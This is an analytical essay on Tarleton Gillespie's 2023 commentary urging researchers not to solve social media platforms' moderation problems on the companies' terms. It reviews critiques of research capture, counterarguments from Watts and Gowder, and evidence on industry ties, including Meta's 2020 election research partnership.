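# Tarleton Gillespie's "The Fact of Content Moderation" and the case against solving platforms' problems for them

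## The essay, its author and the research tradition behind it

Tarleton Gillespie's *The Fact of Content Moderation* (2023), subtitled "Let's Not Solve the Platforms' Problems for Them", is a four-page commentary in the journal *Media and Communication*. Gillespie, a media scholar at Microsoft Research with an affiliated post at Cornell University, told social scientists that they need not solve the problems social media companies have created, "at least not on the terms in which they offer them".

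Content moderation is the setting and enforcing of rules on what users may post on a platform and how widely the platform shows their posts. A platform is a company's service, such as Facebook, YouTube or Reddit, that hosts, organises and circulates users' posts, most of which the company did not make or commission. Penalties range from a warning to the suspension of an account. Scholars differ on how much the term covers. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, define moderation as the means by which a platform makes content and behaviour conform to its own standards and to the law, so moderation begins after the rules are set. Gillespie, Aufderheide and colleagues (2020), in *Expanding the debate about content moderation*, include the rules themselves, along with the workers, the software and the appeals procedures. Only this wider definition covers where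 the rules come from.

### Who moderates, and when scholars took notice

In September 2016 Facebook deleted a post by the Norwegian journalist Tom Egeland that contained *The Terror of War*, Nick Ut's 1972 photograph of children running from a napalm attack, one of them a naked girl. The company suspended Egeland, deleted the picture again when the newspaper *Aftenposten* and Norway's prime minister posted it, and backed down after more than a week of bad press. As Gillespie explained in *Custodians of the Internet* (2018), a paid human reviewer almost certainly deleted Egeland's post, although much of the coverage treated the deletion as thoughtless, even automatic. Facebook's trainers had used the photograph to teach reviewers what to take down.

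The profession that writes and enforces such rules, and the company departments that house it, are called trust and safety. The policy teams at the top are small. In 2009, about 150 of Facebook's 850 employees handled complaints themselves, by hand. By May 2017, the company depended on some 4,500 reviewers, outside contractors did most of the front-line work, and Mark Zuckerberg was promising 3,000 more reviewers. A contract reviewer sees a post that a user or a piece of software has flagged, usually without the surrounding conversation, and has a few seconds to delete it, leave it up or pass it to the company. The journalist Adrian Chen found reviewers in the Philippines earning between one and four dollars an hour in 2014. Volunteers do much of the remaining work, such as running Reddit's individual forums, and ordinary users supply the complaints. Automated filters have since taken over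 part of the job, most clearly for material such as child sexual abuse imagery, according to *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023).

For years few outsiders paid attention to content moderation. The companies preferred it that way, since visible moderation conflicted with their claim to be open and neutral hosts. Early press coverage mostly caught platforms making silly decisions. It grew more serious after Facebook's training documents leaked in 2012, and again in 2014 with Chen's report and Gamergate, the harassment campaign against women in gaming. Then the 2016 American election made fake news a national worry. Academic work grew along with the alarm and tended to follow its subjects, a tendency Gillespie and colleagues complained about. The 2016 election had put misinformation first, the Christchurch mosque shootings of 2019 moved hate and terrorism to the top, and Covid-19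 brought misinformation back. Meanwhile, Germany already required platforms to delete obviously unlawful posts within 24 hours, and the United States Congress was calling in chief executives. Scholars who took up moderation in these years therefore entered a field where companies, legislators and journalists had already decided which problems were urgent.

### From *Custodians* to the commentary

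Gillespie's central claim in *Custodians of the Internet* is that moderation is what platforms sell, whereas the companies described it as janitorial work on the edge of their real business. He argues that anyone can build a website where people post whatever they like, but it would soon fill with hatred and pornography and lose its visitors. A platform adds selection to the open web, removing some posts and recommending others to produce a feed that people will come back to.

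Two stories support the claim. Tila Tequila, an early online celebrity, left the social network Friendster after it had deleted her profile five times, and took 40,000 followers to MySpace, whose traffic jumped that day. In 2016 Google, Salesforce and Disney all decided against buying Twitter, and part of the financial press wondered whether harassment on the site had made it unsellable. These anecdotes make it plausible that moderation can help or hurt a company, but they don't establish that it is the essence of the product. That is partly a matter of definition, and Gillespie included moderation in his definition of a platform. But if the claim is even roughly right, it is awkward for researchers, because a scholar who helps a company moderate better is helping to improve its product.

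An early version of the 2023 complaint appeared in the same year as the book. *Moderation Is The Commodity*, an excerpt that the technology blog Techdirt ran alongside a gathering of platform companies at Santa Clara University, objects that companies too often discuss moderation as a problem to be solved "privately and reactively". It proposes that they share the judgment as well as the labour with the public, and does not tell academics to keep their distance.

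Nine scholars wrote the 2020 paper after a roundtable at an internet research conference. Its proposals all went beyond Facebook. Gillespie's own contribution dealt with the companies that platforms depend on, such as web hosts and app stores, which can drop an entire site and rarely explain why. Sarah Myers West reported that people whose accounts had been suspended often minded losing contact with distant relatives, or losing the followers to whom they sold their art, more than losing the chance to speak. Ysabel Gerrard asked what rules would suit a start-up that becomes popular before it has hired any moderators. The stated purpose throughout was better policy. Patricia Aufderheide wanted legislators to receive research in "usable, even actionable bullet points", to counter corporate lobbying.

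Compared with that, the 2023 commentary looks like a reversal. In 2020 Gillespie and Aufderheide opened by saying that scholarship faced "an urgent challenge of relevance for policy formation". Less than three years later, Gillespie's commentary used the phrase "the Fallacy of Urgency" in a section heading and advised researchers to stand aside from the rush to solve immediate problems. The commentary also addresses fellow researchers rather than policymakers, and it is suspicious of the usefulness that the 2020 piece aimed for.

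Much of the diagnosis stayed the same, though. In 2020, Gillespie and his co-authors held that work on automatic detection had crowded out software that might help human moderators and communities understand their own norms. In 2023, he complained that research friendly to the industry crowds out critical, feminist and postcolonial work. In both texts he treats some of moderation's dilemmas as permanent and calls for a wider view, and even the phrase "the very fact of moderation" was already in his 2018 book. Some of the change in tone may also be due to authorship, since eight other people contributed to the earlier paper. It seems fairest to read the commentary as the old diagnosis with another possible cause added, the researchers who answer platforms' calls for help.

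Gillespie submitted the piece on 15 December 2022, less than two months after Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter, and the journal published it on 28 June 2023 in an issue on data power, "A Datafied Society". Gillespie mentions Musk only once, as proof that the argument over moderation can itself become a political weapon, a game of "should he or shouldn't he". The piece is a commentary and reports no data of its own. Its claims about the state of the field rest on citations and on Gillespie's long acquaintance with the field, which is reasonable for the genre but leaves the factual claims open to checking.

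Gillespie argues that the sense of urgency around platforms leads researchers to accept the companies' account of what is wrong. He also argues that the existence of moderation and the institutions growing up around it will matter more in the long run than how well anyone performs it. In his view, researchers who help are becoming part of that arrangement.

### Administrative and critical research

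The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, a Viennese émigré who ran the Office of Radio Research at Columbia University, drew the underlying distinction between administrative and critical research in his 1941 paper *Remarks on Administrative and Critical Communications Research*. He defined administrative research as research in the service of a public or private agency. The agency has a purpose, such as selling soap or explaining a government policy, and the researcher finds out who is listening, what they like and what effect the message has. The researcher therefore works from the standpoint of the institutions running a system.

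Lazarsfeld illustrated it with a fable that today reads like a moderation case. A popular radio programme carries a talk on subversive foreigners, and hostility to foreigners in general breaks out across the country. The alarmed broadcasters call in interviewers, pollsters and a social psychologist. These researchers work out which listeners took the talk the wrong way and pre-test broadcasts to calm them. Charts then show hostility falling. The people in charge uneasily recall at the end that the topic was suggested by an acquaintance from a group lobbying for stricter control of foreigners, and they resolve to be more careful. Nobody in the fable asks how a few networks gained the power to set off hostility nationwide.

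Lazarsfeld described critical research as the study of the media's general role in society, "prior and in addition to" any special purpose. He took the idea from Max Horkheimer and the examples from Theodor Adorno, both of the Frankfurt School of social theorists. Critical researchers ask who organises and controls the media, and which ideas never reach the public because they would not be profitable. They want to know how a system came about, whom it serves and how it could be different, and they judge it by some explicit notion of human values. Lazarsfeld conceded the objection that critical research spends much of its effort on "showing up" things rather than finding facts or proposing remedies. He still wanted it joined with empirical work, for which critical theory would supply better questions.

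Todd Gitlin, then at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Media Sociology* (1978) that the attempt to combine critical and administrative research had failed and that administrative research had come to dominate. He charged Lazarsfeld's school with counting small, short-term changes in opinion while ignoring why it mattered that mass broadcasting existed at all, and in corporate hands. In his account, the administrative researcher looks at society from the "command-posts" of the institutions that want to manage it, and would never ask why radios and televisions became household goods rather than public ones. Gillespie borrowed this definition but labeled it the "administrative mentality". Gitlin had used that phrase for something slightly different, the go-between's wish for harmony among universities, foundations, companies and the state.

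Gitlin's evidence varies in strength. Macfadden Publications, which hoped to sell more copies of its magazine *True Story*, paid for the school's best-known study, a survey of how people in Decatur, Illinois, influenced one another's choices. The researchers interviewed only women, and asked about shopping, fashion and films as well as public affairs. Gitlin's claim that the sponsor's interests explain the researchers' choices is an inference, though a good one. The evidence about the Rockefeller Foundation includes testimony from Adorno, whom Lazarsfeld had hired to study music on the radio. Adorno recalled that the foundation's charter confined the work to "the limits of the commercial radio system", and the foundation declined to renew the music project in 1939. But Lazarsfeld also blamed Adorno's disrespect for empirical procedures, so the episode doesn't show whether funders or temperaments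 kept the two kinds of research apart. Gitlin described all this as "a powerful convergence of commitments" rather than a conspiracy.

The third source comes from international relations. Robert Cox, who worked at the International Labour Organization for some twenty years before turning to academic work, distinguished two kinds of theory in *Social Forces, States and World Orders* (1981). Problem-solving theory takes the existing order as given and tries to make it run better, while critical theory examines the historical conditions that produced that order. Gillespie's warning against "problem-solving" draws on this distinction and refers to research that accepts both the definition of a problem and the aims of whoever posed it. He ends with Cox's defence against the charge of uselessness, that critical theory's aims are "just as practical" but not bound to the present arrangement.

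Gillespie cites Gitlin and Cox but not Lazarsfeld, the only one of the three who set out to combine the approaches. This omission makes the choice between them look starker than it has to be. The qualification "on the terms in which they offer them" still allows researchers to work on a company's problem after redefining it, which is close to what Lazarsfeld had in mind.

A case from *Custodians of the Internet* shows how different the two kinds of question can be, even when they concern the same facts. A YouTube representative told Gillespie that complaints about videos surge whenever the service opens in a new country. According to the company, new users don't yet know the rules and upload anything, but they soon adopt the community's norms and the complaints subside. One question is what should be done about the surge.

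An administrative researcher would ask how to bring complaints in a new country down to the usual rate sooner. They could take a sample, sort the complaints into correct and mistaken by YouTube's guidelines, show half of the new users a short tutorial, and measure the difference. The study would be useful and quite possibly well done. A critical researcher would ask how YouTube came to decide which of these users' objections count as mistakes, whom that decision suits, and who else might have made it. Gillespie suggested at the time that the surge in complaints might express the new users' values and deserve more weight for that reason. To find out, the researcher would have to ask the complainants what offended them and trace where the guidelines came from. Both researchers could use the same complaints, but the administrative one has to assume an answer to the critical question before counting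 any complaint as mistaken.

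## How researchers come to adopt the companies' questions

A researcher who sets out to count mistaken complaints adopts YouTube's guidelines without being forced to, and much of Gillespie's commentary explains why.

When customers turn on an industry, its companies usually make a show of responsibility and play down how useful the show is to them. Gillespie thinks the platforms' new seriousness about moderation is partly such a show, though he also welcomes it and allows that it may be sincere. Either way, it helps to settle what the problem is, who should deal with it and which remedies are appropriate. He cites, among other works, a 2022 article by Dylan Baker and Alex Hanna, who wanted independent funding for research on AI ethics. Inside the companies, the growth of trust and safety as a profession has established who counts as a user, what counts as harm and what looks like a reasonable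 intervention. The Center for Media at Risk's *Trust & Safety* (2023), an explainer that quotes Gillespie on this point, adds that once a policy enters a company's rules, people judge everything else against it.

According to ADM+S's *Automating safety*, the Australian researchers Rosalie Gillett, Zahra Stardust and Jean Burgess examined how five major platforms defined harm and safety, and what they publicly reported doing about them. The platforms' commitments centered on automated tools for moderating huge volumes of posts. Berkman Klein Center's *Safety for Whom?* quotes the researchers' explanation that platforms select their safety concerns from outside controversies and media panics, then offer solutions that justify spending more on "automated, data-intensive surveillance and verification technologies". If, after a harassment scandal, a company defines the harm as a large number of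 abusive posts, the obvious remedy is a better detector, and a computer scientist who builds one has accepted the company's definition. The study looked at what companies say in public, so it supports the first half of Gillespie's mechanism but doesn't show academics adopting the companies' definitions.

Gillespie describes funding and attention shifting from sociology to legal and economic analysis, from comparisons between countries to American cases, and from interpretation to measurement. Funders treat direct "engagement" with companies as evidence of impact. Junior scholars are offered funded projects, or platform teams persuade them to do unpaid advisory work. Joint conferences and journals concentrate on measuring and reducing harm, while research on labour, subcultures and other ways of moderating gets less attention. This account is plausible, and Gillespie knows the field well,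 but he gives no counts. The field has grown so fast that data-heavy work could be taking a larger share of attention even as the amount of sociology rises.

The mechanism also depends on companies wanting to look responsible. Gillespie wrote that senior leaders at most major platforms seemed to take trust and safety "more seriously than ever before". In June 2023, the month the commentary came out, the journalist Casey Newton asked whether trust and safety had already peaked. Knittel and Menking recall in *Bridging Theory & Practice* that platforms were then laying off whole teams, relaxing policies and cutting budgets for internal research. A company that no longer cares about its reputation has less reason to court academics, though the definitions its departments wrote could remain in use after those departments are gone.

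### A gate and its keeper

Critics usually complain that platforms keep researchers out. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, object that technology companies restrict the data that policymakers need, while the companies' large internal research teams are not obliged to share what they find. *New CITR report on The State of Independent Technology Research*, a 2025 announcement from a coalition that campaigns for such research, reports that 60% of researchers face barriers to essential data and 85% name funding as their biggest challenge.

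Gillespie shares the complaint but thinks access is "not a wall, but a gate". Companies decide which researchers to admit and can withdraw access later, so those with access have a reason to stay on good terms with them. Companies can also ration interviews and visits to protect themselves from unfavourable assessments. A paper listed by the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR, 2024) describes companies both restricting and expanding access. Twitter and Reddit angered scholars by restricting access to their data, while TikTok pleased them by opening an official data channel for researchers in 2023.

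Other writers had already described how this dependence works. Whittaker (2021), in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, argued that modern AI depends on data and computing power held by a few corporations, giving them influence over research as well as products. Whittaker thought this dominance left critical researchers, both inside and outside universities, in a "treacherous position". Matias (2020), in *Why We Need Industry-Independent Research on Tech & Society*, was more concerned with credibility. Matias drew a comparison with a study that encouraged people to keep eating red meat but did not mention the lead author's funding from the beef industry. Matias pointed out that even if the science was good, readers now found it much harder to believe.

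### Capture without access or money

In this debate, capture means drawing researchers into an industry's priorities. In most accounts, companies do this by giving researchers something, such as money or data. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2022), for example, declared at its founding that corporate funding had "captured the focus of thousands of researchers". Gillespie's distinctive claim is that companies can also capture researchers who receive neither money nor data, if they adopt a problem-solving orientation.

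Researchers adopt the companies' questions largely because the problems are urgent. Academics are users and citizens too, and they can see people being harassed or lied to. A scholar who wants to help will naturally take up the problem as everyone is already discussing it, and that framing often comes from the companies. Gillespie adds that the companies need researchers to signal good faith, and can appeal to a real concern for public welfare that their own conduct aroused. Gitlin had described research from the same managerial standpoint, but the researchers he criticised mostly had sponsors. If Gillespie is right, disclosure rules cannot expose this kind of capture, because even a fully captured author may have nothing to disclose.

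Gillespie thinks that researchers who solve the industry's problems on its terms can overlook four things:

- the problems that nobody is inviting them to solve;
- the communities that the industry tends to ignore;
- the solutions that would challenge the industry's business models;
- the dilemmas that have no solution, because people are meant to go on contesting them.

A determined problem-solver could make up for most of these omissions, for instance by working with a neglected community, but would have more trouble with permanent dilemmas. Reasonable people will keep disagreeing about whether the news value of *The Terror of War* outweighs the nudity of the child in it. Software can apply an answer to millions of posts, but someone has to choose the answer, and calling the matter a technical problem hides that choice.

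### Advice from inside an industry lab

Gillespie concedes that it is "odd, maybe problematic" for a Microsoft employee to give this advice. In the conflict-of-interest statement, he mentions the job again and says that the opinions are his own. With the concession, he refers readers to a 2022 article on "the AI ethicist's dilemma" by Henrik Skaug Sætra, Mark Coeckelbergh and John Danaher, subtitled "Fighting big tech by supporting big tech". He returned to the subject on 30 September 2026, in a lunch workshop for graduate students hosted by the AI&U centre at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. AI&U's announcement, *Tarleton Gillespie Keynote Talk*, gives the workshop's theme as "Navigating Uneasy Relationships for Researchers Studying the Tech and AI Industries".

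Gillespie's employment at Microsoft Research doesn't make his argument wrong. Readers can judge his reasons for themselves, and a crude bias towards the industry would more likely have led him to call for cooperation with it. Microsoft Research may also be unusual. Mary Gray, a colleague there who commented on a draft of the essay, told an audience at UC Irvine in 2020 that it was more or less "the last institution standing" in giving its researchers academic freedom. Gray was describing her own employer, but such freedom would help explain how Gillespie came to write the essay.

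Gillespie's job at Microsoft matters because he holds that closeness between researchers and companies is consequential in itself, and he is closer to a company than most of his readers are. Microsoft owns LinkedIn, which has its own moderation problems, yet the commentary takes its examples from Facebook and Twitter. Telling scholars to leave those companies' problems alone does little harm to his employer. A senior researcher on a corporate salary can also decline to be useful more easily than a junior scholar who needs the next grant.

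### The case for solving problems

Duncan Watts, a sociologist who then also worked at Microsoft Research, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2017 article, so working there can hardly explain either view by itself.

Watts started from the problem that social science has many theories of the same thing, and they cannot all be true. Two well-known models explain how fads and riots spread, one by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) and the other by the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch (1992). Each rests on assumptions that, if true, would make the other false. Scholars had cited both thousands of times but in more than twenty years had scarcely noticed the conflict. Watts doubted that more data would help, because a decade of new data had mostly added new models. Journals reward novelty within a discipline, and researchers gain little by reconciling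 two disciplines.

A practical problem would supply the missing discipline, because a solution has to work no matter which theory it came from. If a team must get more neighbours to cooperate and two theories recommend opposite measures, the team has to find out which is right. Watts wanted the answer to feed back into theory, so that research would be both useful and fundamental. One of the few examples he could find in social science was *Personal Influence*, the Decatur study that Gitlin had treated as a warning.

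His proposal did not require most social science to change, and he thought challenging common-sense assumptions about society was also valuable. Suitable problems would be hard but solvable without a complete theory of social life, and outsiders should be able to understand the problem and check the solution. He thought even one research centre could make exciting progress within a decade.

One of Watts's sample problems is "How do I maximize the impact of my advertising spending?", and the others concern productivity in an organisation and helpful behaviour in a community. In the 2018 Kellogg Insight interview *How Can Social Science Become More Solutions-Oriented?*, he added the reorganisation of Microsoft under its chief executive, Satya Nadella. He believed a century of management research offered no instructions for it. He also called for more collaboration between industry and universities,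 since companies own much of the data and academics have much of the expertise.

Gillespie's one-sentence answer to Watts is that calls for problem-solving too often show "a troubling disregard as to where those problems come from". This is a fair criticism of the samples. The "I" with the advertising budget is a manager, and nobody has asked whether the people who see the advertisements have a different problem. A test of what works also needs a measure of success, which the person posing the problem usually supplies. But Gillespie doesn't reply to the complaint about incompatible theories. Watts's method also doesn't require managers to choose the problems, since a tenants' association could pose one that was just as testable.

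Paul Gowder, a law professor and political scientist, makes a case with much more at stake in *The Networked Leviathan* (2023). The book begins with the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar, where the military spread propaganda over Facebook, and with the attack on the United States Capitol on 6 January 2021. The companies' leaders wanted neither. Gowder imagines that Mark Zuckerberg would have given up about 15% of his Facebook wealth if a genie had offered to cancel the genocide in exchange. The interests of the companies and the public therefore sometimes coincide, and even then the companies often fail because they lack the ability to act. Facebook, for example, had not built the capacity to moderate in the language of the incitement. Companies also give in to politicians and pursue short-term profit against their own long-term interests.

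Gowder compares platforms to weak states that cannot suppress the pirates on their coasts, and whose neighbours have selfish reasons to help them govern. Political scientists have long studied how knowledge from the edges of a territory reaches its rulers, and how rulers can bind themselves to rules, so scholars have expertise the platforms need. The book proposes paid groups of randomly selected ordinary people, with access to internal company information, authority over appeals and some power to veto rule changes. Governments would help companies set up these groups, and would coerce the companies where necessary.

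Gowder takes no position on whether the platforms' business model does more harm than good: "First, let's solve the genocides and coup attempts". Gillespie distrusts this order of work. Gowder was also a paid consultant to Facebook in 2018 and 2019, including on the design of its Oversight Board. Gowder discloses this at length in an appendix, and praises Gillespie's own thoughts on such entanglements. Gowder also complains there that critics who know little about the companies' constraints, and insiders with tainted motives, dominate the debate, a complaint that is awkward for anyone who advises scholars to keep away from the companies.

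Gillespie's argument does provide an answer. Marking out a region of shared interests already defines the problem, and while genocide clearly belongs in that region, someone has to decide which lesser harms do. Any capacity scholars help build will also outlast the emergency. Gowder concedes part of this, calling the danger that better tools for governing users will become better tools for exploiting them "real and serious". He also titles one section "Facebook Probably Shouldn't Have Been in Myanmar at All", a view that would fit in critical research.

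### Two readings of the advice

Neither Watts nor Gowder was responding to the commentary, and nobody seems to have published an article-length rebuttal of it. The objections have to come from works that take the opposite view and from analysis of Gillespie's text.

That text supports two pieces of advice. The weaker is that researchers shouldn't accept the companies' definition of a problem, which fits the statement that solving these problems "need not be our job", with its qualification about the companies' terms. The stronger is that researchers shouldn't solve the problems at all, which fits the subtitle and the later sentence that researchers "can and should opt to stand aside".

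The weak reading is hard to dispute, and it allows plenty of practical work. ADM+S describes a workshop on gendered harms online, where Gillett and the legal scholar Anjalee de Silva brought together academics and civil society groups to learn from the experience of users who had been harmed. A reporting tool based on that experience would solve a problem as users define it. Gowder's proposal is mostly compatible with the weak reading too, since no company asked for randomly chosen members of the public to veto its rules.

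The strong reading of Gillespie's argument also requires that helping platforms does harm even after a researcher has redefined the problem. His reason is that researchers who help become part of the institutional arrangement that keeps platforms in place. They may well, but he gives no case in which that harm outweighed the good the help did. Declining to help may not keep researchers out of the arrangement either, because a company can cite the critics it tolerates or employs as proof of its openness.

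Capture without ties is also hard to recognise. Ties often leave traces. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects to academics relying on platforms' own classifiers and concepts, and a reader can in principle find out whose classifier a study used. Without ties, the only sign is that the researcher agrees with the company, and people can agree for good reasons. A company, a scholar and a victim may all call a threat harmful because it is harmful. They also react to the same massacres and elections, so their priorities will move together even if none of them influences the others. If every agreement counts as capture, no evidence could count against the claim that a researcher has been captured.

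Gillespie does not propose a test of whether companies influence how researchers define harm. A fair test would look at cases where users describe a harm that a company's rules leave out, and check whether researchers without ties to the company follow the users or the rules, and whether they give reasons. Influence would also be the more likely explanation if academic categories changed soon after a company revised its own and nothing else had happened to explain the change.

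Some work is difficult to classify. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) treats moderation as a problem of combining many separate interventions into a strategy for a whole platform, and tests the idea in simulations. It says that it does not determine what platforms or society ought to optimise, and cites Gillespie among the governance scholars who can inform those objectives. A suspicious reader might see this as a purely problem-solving orientation that leaves the aims to others, but it could equally be an honest division of labour.

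People currently being harmed have the best reason to object to the strong reading. Gillespie answers appeals to urgency by saying that today's problems have "been urgent far longer than the social media companies that now face them". This is true of harassment and propaganda, but it doesn't help someone receiving threats this week or make those threats less urgent. A better reply would be that platforms have the money and staff to solve their own problems, which leaves academics free for questions the companies will never ask. That works only while the companies do the job, and the layoffs of 2023 suggest that they may not. It is also uncertain what academics would achieve by standing aside. The technology scholar danah boyd, interviewed in Journal of Cultural Economy's *A Sociology of Dragons*, thinks that current methods of critique are no longer fit for purpose.

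Gillespie says some of the solutions he hopes for lie "far down the road". Someone under attack could reasonably accept that some scholars should work on those solutions, as long as others dealt with the attack.

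## What the evidence on industry ties shows

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, a January 2026 preprint by Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, comes close to testing Gillespie's claim that proximity to industry changes which questions researchers ask. It traces the links between technology companies and the scholars who write about social media in the most prestigious science journals.

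### Counting the ties

The team collected 295 articles by 1,210 authors from *Science*, *Nature*, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) and four related journals. For each author, they recorded every year the person worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from one of them, or collaborated with their employees. They found these ties in an open database of publications and in the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships, and checked every funding and employment tie by hand. They counted an article as having a disclosable tie if at least one author had a tie recent enough to fall under the journal's competing-interest rules, which cover the previous three years at *Nature*, four at PNAS and five at *Science*.

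By this definition, 49% of the articles had a disclosable tie, but a reader could have learned of a tie from the article itself in only 20% of cases. Of the 227 articles with a declaration of no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Articles with ties had roughly twice the impact of the others, measured by citations, news stories and mentions in policy documents.

The 49% figure overstates how common ties are among researchers. Only 21% of individual authors had one, but a single tied co-author puts the whole article in the tied group. The top tenth of authors also held 79% of all company-years of support. A company-year is one year of funding from or collaboration with one company. Authors with six or more articles in the collection almost always had a tie. Of the academics who edited the articles, 34% had ties, and none of the published articles disclosed them.

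Anyone who had recently written a paper with Gillespie would count as tied to Microsoft, so a tie in this sense is much weaker than capture. But the count is also too low. When the team compared editors' CVs with the public records, they found that the records included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Their boldest estimate, that about 80% of the articles had a tie somewhere among authors, editors and reviewers, is also the least certain, because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who let the journals name them, about 30% of whom had ties.

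The finding most relevant to Gillespie's claim is that industry ties varied by topic. The team sorted the articles into five groups according to the references they shared. Ties were about as common as expected in research on mental health, social networks and political behaviour. They were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, which leaned towards experiments with false headlines, and sparse in research on platform dynamics. That distribution would suit a company that wanted the public to blame users rather than product design.

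The companies did not necessarily cause this pattern. As Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge, industry ties may change what scientists work on, or companies may simply support scientists who already had convenient interests. Companies and scientists may also both have been reacting to the 2016 election. The analysis compares whole topics and can't show whether tied researchers frame a question differently, or reach different findings, within the same topic. The team has not released its data because readers could identify individuals in it, so outsiders can't recheck how the team classified a given article. One team member, Jevin West, was senior personnel on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018, though he received none of the money.

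The choice of journals also limits the test. Much of the research that Gillespie considers neglected appears in books and media studies journals, so a count of articles in *Science* and *Nature* can't show whether anything is crowding that research out.

### Selection, distraction and data

Three months earlier, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, by the same four researchers, had described how such a pattern could arise. None of the mechanisms it describes requires fraud. In "industrial selection", a company chooses among honest scientists who use different methods, funds those whose methods tend to produce results it likes, and then does not interfere with their work. Drug companies did this by funding scientists whose methods tended to find anti-arrhythmic heart drugs safe and effective. Those scientists often became prominent because of the funding.

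In "industrial distraction", a company pays for sound research into another cause of the harm its product does. Coca-Cola funded work on sedentary lifestyles and obesity. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage users from sharing false posts. The labels may help, but the research shifts the focus to fixing users' behaviour.

Platforms can have a similar effect on researchers with no industry ties by controlling access to data. For years their data channels gave outsiders some information about what users posted and shared, very little about what users saw, and no way to examine how the recommendation systems worked. Researchers study what they can get data on, so they studied users. This is closer than the other two mechanisms to Gillespie's idea of capture without money, although it still depends on what the company allows people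 to see.

The historical cases are better documented than the technology ones, for which the paper mostly offers examples that fit its argument. Its authors also reject "an absolute firewall" between universities and industry, because collaboration can supply data that nobody could otherwise get. The largest such collaboration shows how access works in much more detail.

### Meta's 2020 election study

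In 2020 a group of academics got the chance to run experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the American presidential election. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta's researchers started the partnership with Talia Jomini Stroud of that university and Joshua Tucker of New York University. Stroud and Tucker chose 15 more academics. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from it, and Meta had no right to block unfavourable findings.

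Three of the first four papers, published in July 2023, reported experiments, which Iyer (2023) summarises in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. One replaced the algorithm's selection of posts with a chronological feed, another removed reshared posts, and the last cut material from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The changes altered what people saw, in some cases dramatically, but had no detectable effect on polarization over three months.

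The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who spent more than 500 hours in its meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but concluded that the project should not be a model for others, because the academics had "independence by permission". In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Wagner about what that meant in practice.

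The academics had final say over research design, analysis and wording, but Meta could refuse anything on privacy or legal grounds. Some of the academics wanted to invent new features and test whether these reduced polarization or helped people believe true things, but Meta would not let them propose changes that required new engineering. They could only switch an existing feature off or turn it down. This let them test whether Facebook's current design does harm compared with a slightly different version, but not whether a better design was possible.

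The academics never held the raw data on individual users, so they also depended on Meta's researchers for access. One team asked for data on who follows whom, which is useful for studying how posts spread, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said that they could have done something with network data after all, and that another team on the project was using a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. He did see Meta's researchers freely offer suggestions about methods, which the academics sometimes took.

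Meta's researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and they had told Wagner that these were probably the least likely to find large effects. The experiments were also the quickest to analyse, leading journals favour causal evidence, and the academics agreed to the plan, though a cynic would conclude that Meta wanted the first headlines to be about null results. One alternative was to begin with a comprehensive account of how information moved through Facebook. Its lead author was an assistant professor who needed the publication for tenure, but that paper would have taken much longer.

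Meta used the early results to defend its platforms. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, Clegg (2023), the company's president of global affairs, wrote that they added to research finding "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization. Hardly any serious critic had claimed that the features alone did. Meta had wanted to release this statement before the papers came out, but held it back when Stroud and Tucker objected. The journal *Science* disputed Clegg's interpretation, and Wagner thought *Science* was right. In 2024, a fifth paper reported on people whom the researchers had paid to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and Meta again pointed to the small effects. Matthew Gentzkow, one of the paper's lead authors, replied that the team was not ruling out a contribution to polarization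 "in other ways over time" (Hendrix and Barrett, 2024, *The Politics of Social Media Research*). By then Meta had said it had no plans to allow another round of election research in 2024.

Nothing in Wagner's account suggests that Meta dictated a finding, and some of the academics had long been critics of the company. Meta exerted influence by deciding beforehand which experiments were possible and by telling the public afterward what the results meant. This is a strong example of the gatekeeping Gillespie described. It is weaker evidence that access makes researchers timid, since these researchers publicly contradicted Meta.

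### The algorithm changed during the experiment

A more serious problem with the chronological-feed experiment emerged in September 2024. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and used Facebook's algorithm as its control. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to limit the spread of harmful material, including false claims of voter fraud. The control was therefore not the algorithm Facebook normally used, and the published paper did not mention the changes.

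Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, estimated how much the emergency changes might have affected the result. The original experiment had found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day. If the emergency changes caused that whole drop and applied throughout the experiment, then without them the algorithmic feed's share would still have been about 22% below the chronological feed's, roughly half the reported difference. This estimate is rough because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and their periods don't match exactly.

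The original team replied in a letter that *Science* published with the criticism. They had already warned in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results, but readers had no way of knowing that the system had changed midway. According to Courthouse News, Wagner told the journal's editor that Facebook had publicly announced changes at the time, though the researchers hadn't discussed them much. *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, from a separate exchange about the project, objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the break-glass measures, and treats the omission as a problem for the reliability of the data. A December 2024 paper from the project did examine the measures. It found that views of widely shared misinformation had fallen almost to zero in the two weeks before the election, and credited the company's stepped-up moderation,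 including these measures.

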